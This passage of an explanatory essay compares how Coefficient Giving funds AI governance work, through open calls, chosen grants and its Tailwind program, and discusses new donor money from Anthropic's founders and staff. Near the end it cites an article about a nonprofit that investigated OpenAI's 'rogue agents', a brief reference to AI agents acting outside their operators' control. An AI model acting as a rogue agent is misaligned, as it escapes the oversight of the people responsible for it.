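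A team that wanted to advise Congress on a bill would be a less natural fit, though founders may propose their own ideas. It would probably do better to approach Caleb Watney, who now oversees grants for American policy. Coefficient Giving's newsletters up to November 2026 describe Tailwind as still open and mention no new call for AI governance. The closest was a $10 million to $30 million call on AI and global health, which accepted applications until 21 August.

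### Open calls and chosen grants compared

The open call was fair in that everyone could read the same criteria and apply, but the standard rose partway through, rejected applicants rarely learned why, and Open Philanthropy warned that familiarity with its general outlook would probably help. Still, people can compete for a chosen grant only if they know that the funder is looking. Grantmakers choosing founders rely on whom they know or can find, and their own backgrounds may be narrow. One commenter under Muehlhauser's May post said that the four recent graduates Muehlhauser had mentioned hiring had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

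Tailwind is a compromise between an open call and projects chosen by the funder. Anyone can submit an idea, and Coefficient Giving publishes a list of projects it wants. It is also sending out talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. The scouts and referrals will bring in some people who would never have applied, but mostly people whom a scout or referrer already knows.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reviews applications with few permanent staff. A commenter whom Muehlhauser addressed as Scott, who had sometimes done this work himself, said the fund temporarily hires experienced people who spend a month or two looking into organizations and then move millions of dollars, largely to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and that if it doesn't, the fund must be doing harm.

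Muehlhauser said a good organization might still need money because it wanted other donors, was waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue, or had uses for the money that were good but not good enough. Many of the fund's recent grantees had also received his team's money. But he had private information that made him doubt some of them, and he wondered whether people with more time would have chosen the same groups.

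He explains in his reply why temporary reviewers make some mistakes, but he doesn't show that the mistakes outweigh the benefit of more reviewers. Coefficient Giving could have kept the governance call open with a higher standard and hired reviewers for it. The call's terms already allowed outside advisers to help assess applications. Reading even 1,000 EOIs at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, about six weeks of one person's time, although investigating the best of them would take much longer.

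The Survival and Flourishing Fund also did more for some newcomers, such as the Center for AI Policy. Yet a speaker in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* called the fund "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows, even though it accepts applications.

Large grants to chosen projects use much less staff time per dollar than small ones. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to make more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Reaching $30 million would take 75 grants of $400,000, or about three every two weeks, while one seed grant of $20 million would cover two-thirds of it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new alignment research organization, Resolution, as much as 400 grants of $400,000. It also approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, while an applicant to the governance call might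 have waited 21 days for an answer to the first form. That speed depended on the reputation of the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

The best argument for chosen grants is that a funder who only reads applications will never fund something that nobody proposes. But the method depends heavily on staff identifying the right gaps. Open Philanthropy once saw it as an advantage that its grantees followed their own approaches and disagreed with each other. A founder recruited to fill a particular gap is less independent, even if the plan changes to suit the founder.

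Outsiders are also less able to judge the choices now. On the same podcast Oli, evidently Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, praised GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, for letting donors follow its reasoning. He thought Open Philanthropy had "largely abandoned that as the central project". His complaint is partly justified for AI policy, where the staff now choose more of the projects and no longer publish explanations of most grants.

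### New donors from Anthropic

Coefficient Giving may soon be a smaller part of the field. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares, but many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

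Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI governance. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they paid out 10% a year, all causes together would get $37 billion. If 1% of that went to AI governance, the field would get $370 million a year, nearly twice what the 12 American policy organizations counted earlier received in total from Open Philanthropy between 2018 and 2025.

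According to AP, Berger said in a public discussion in late July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". It is giving more now partly so that grantees will be large enough to use the new money when it arrives. In global health, it is also paying for new funds that could each spend $100 million or more from other donors.

In May, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists already hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of that money was waiting on a very small number of advisers. If the new donors all hire those advisers, the shortage of staff will get worse and the choice of grants will change little. Some may give through other funds instead. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, has hired a full-time team for a new Transformative AI Fund. The closed governance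 call would also have helped these donors by supplying proposals that applicants had already agreed to share.

New donors could end policy groups' dependence on a single couple's foundation. A think tank that Good Ventures has supported for years could find someone else to pay half its budget, and Anthropic employees giving their own money could support lobbying, which Good Ventures cannot. But money earned from Anthropic would make the old charge of a conflict of interest harder to answer. Moskovitz could say that his fortune came from Facebook, whereas a group dependent on gifts from Anthropic's staff would be recommending rules for the company that made its donors rich.

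The money would also rise and fall with the industry. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a drop in AI companies' share prices would shrink the budget for examining them when that work might matter most. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the founders' pledge would fall from $112 billion to $56 billion. That would still be far more than anyone has spent on AI governance, but groups that had hired people expecting annual gifts of shares would have to cut staff. Two- or three-year grants, paid in cash at the start, would protect them from most of that risk.
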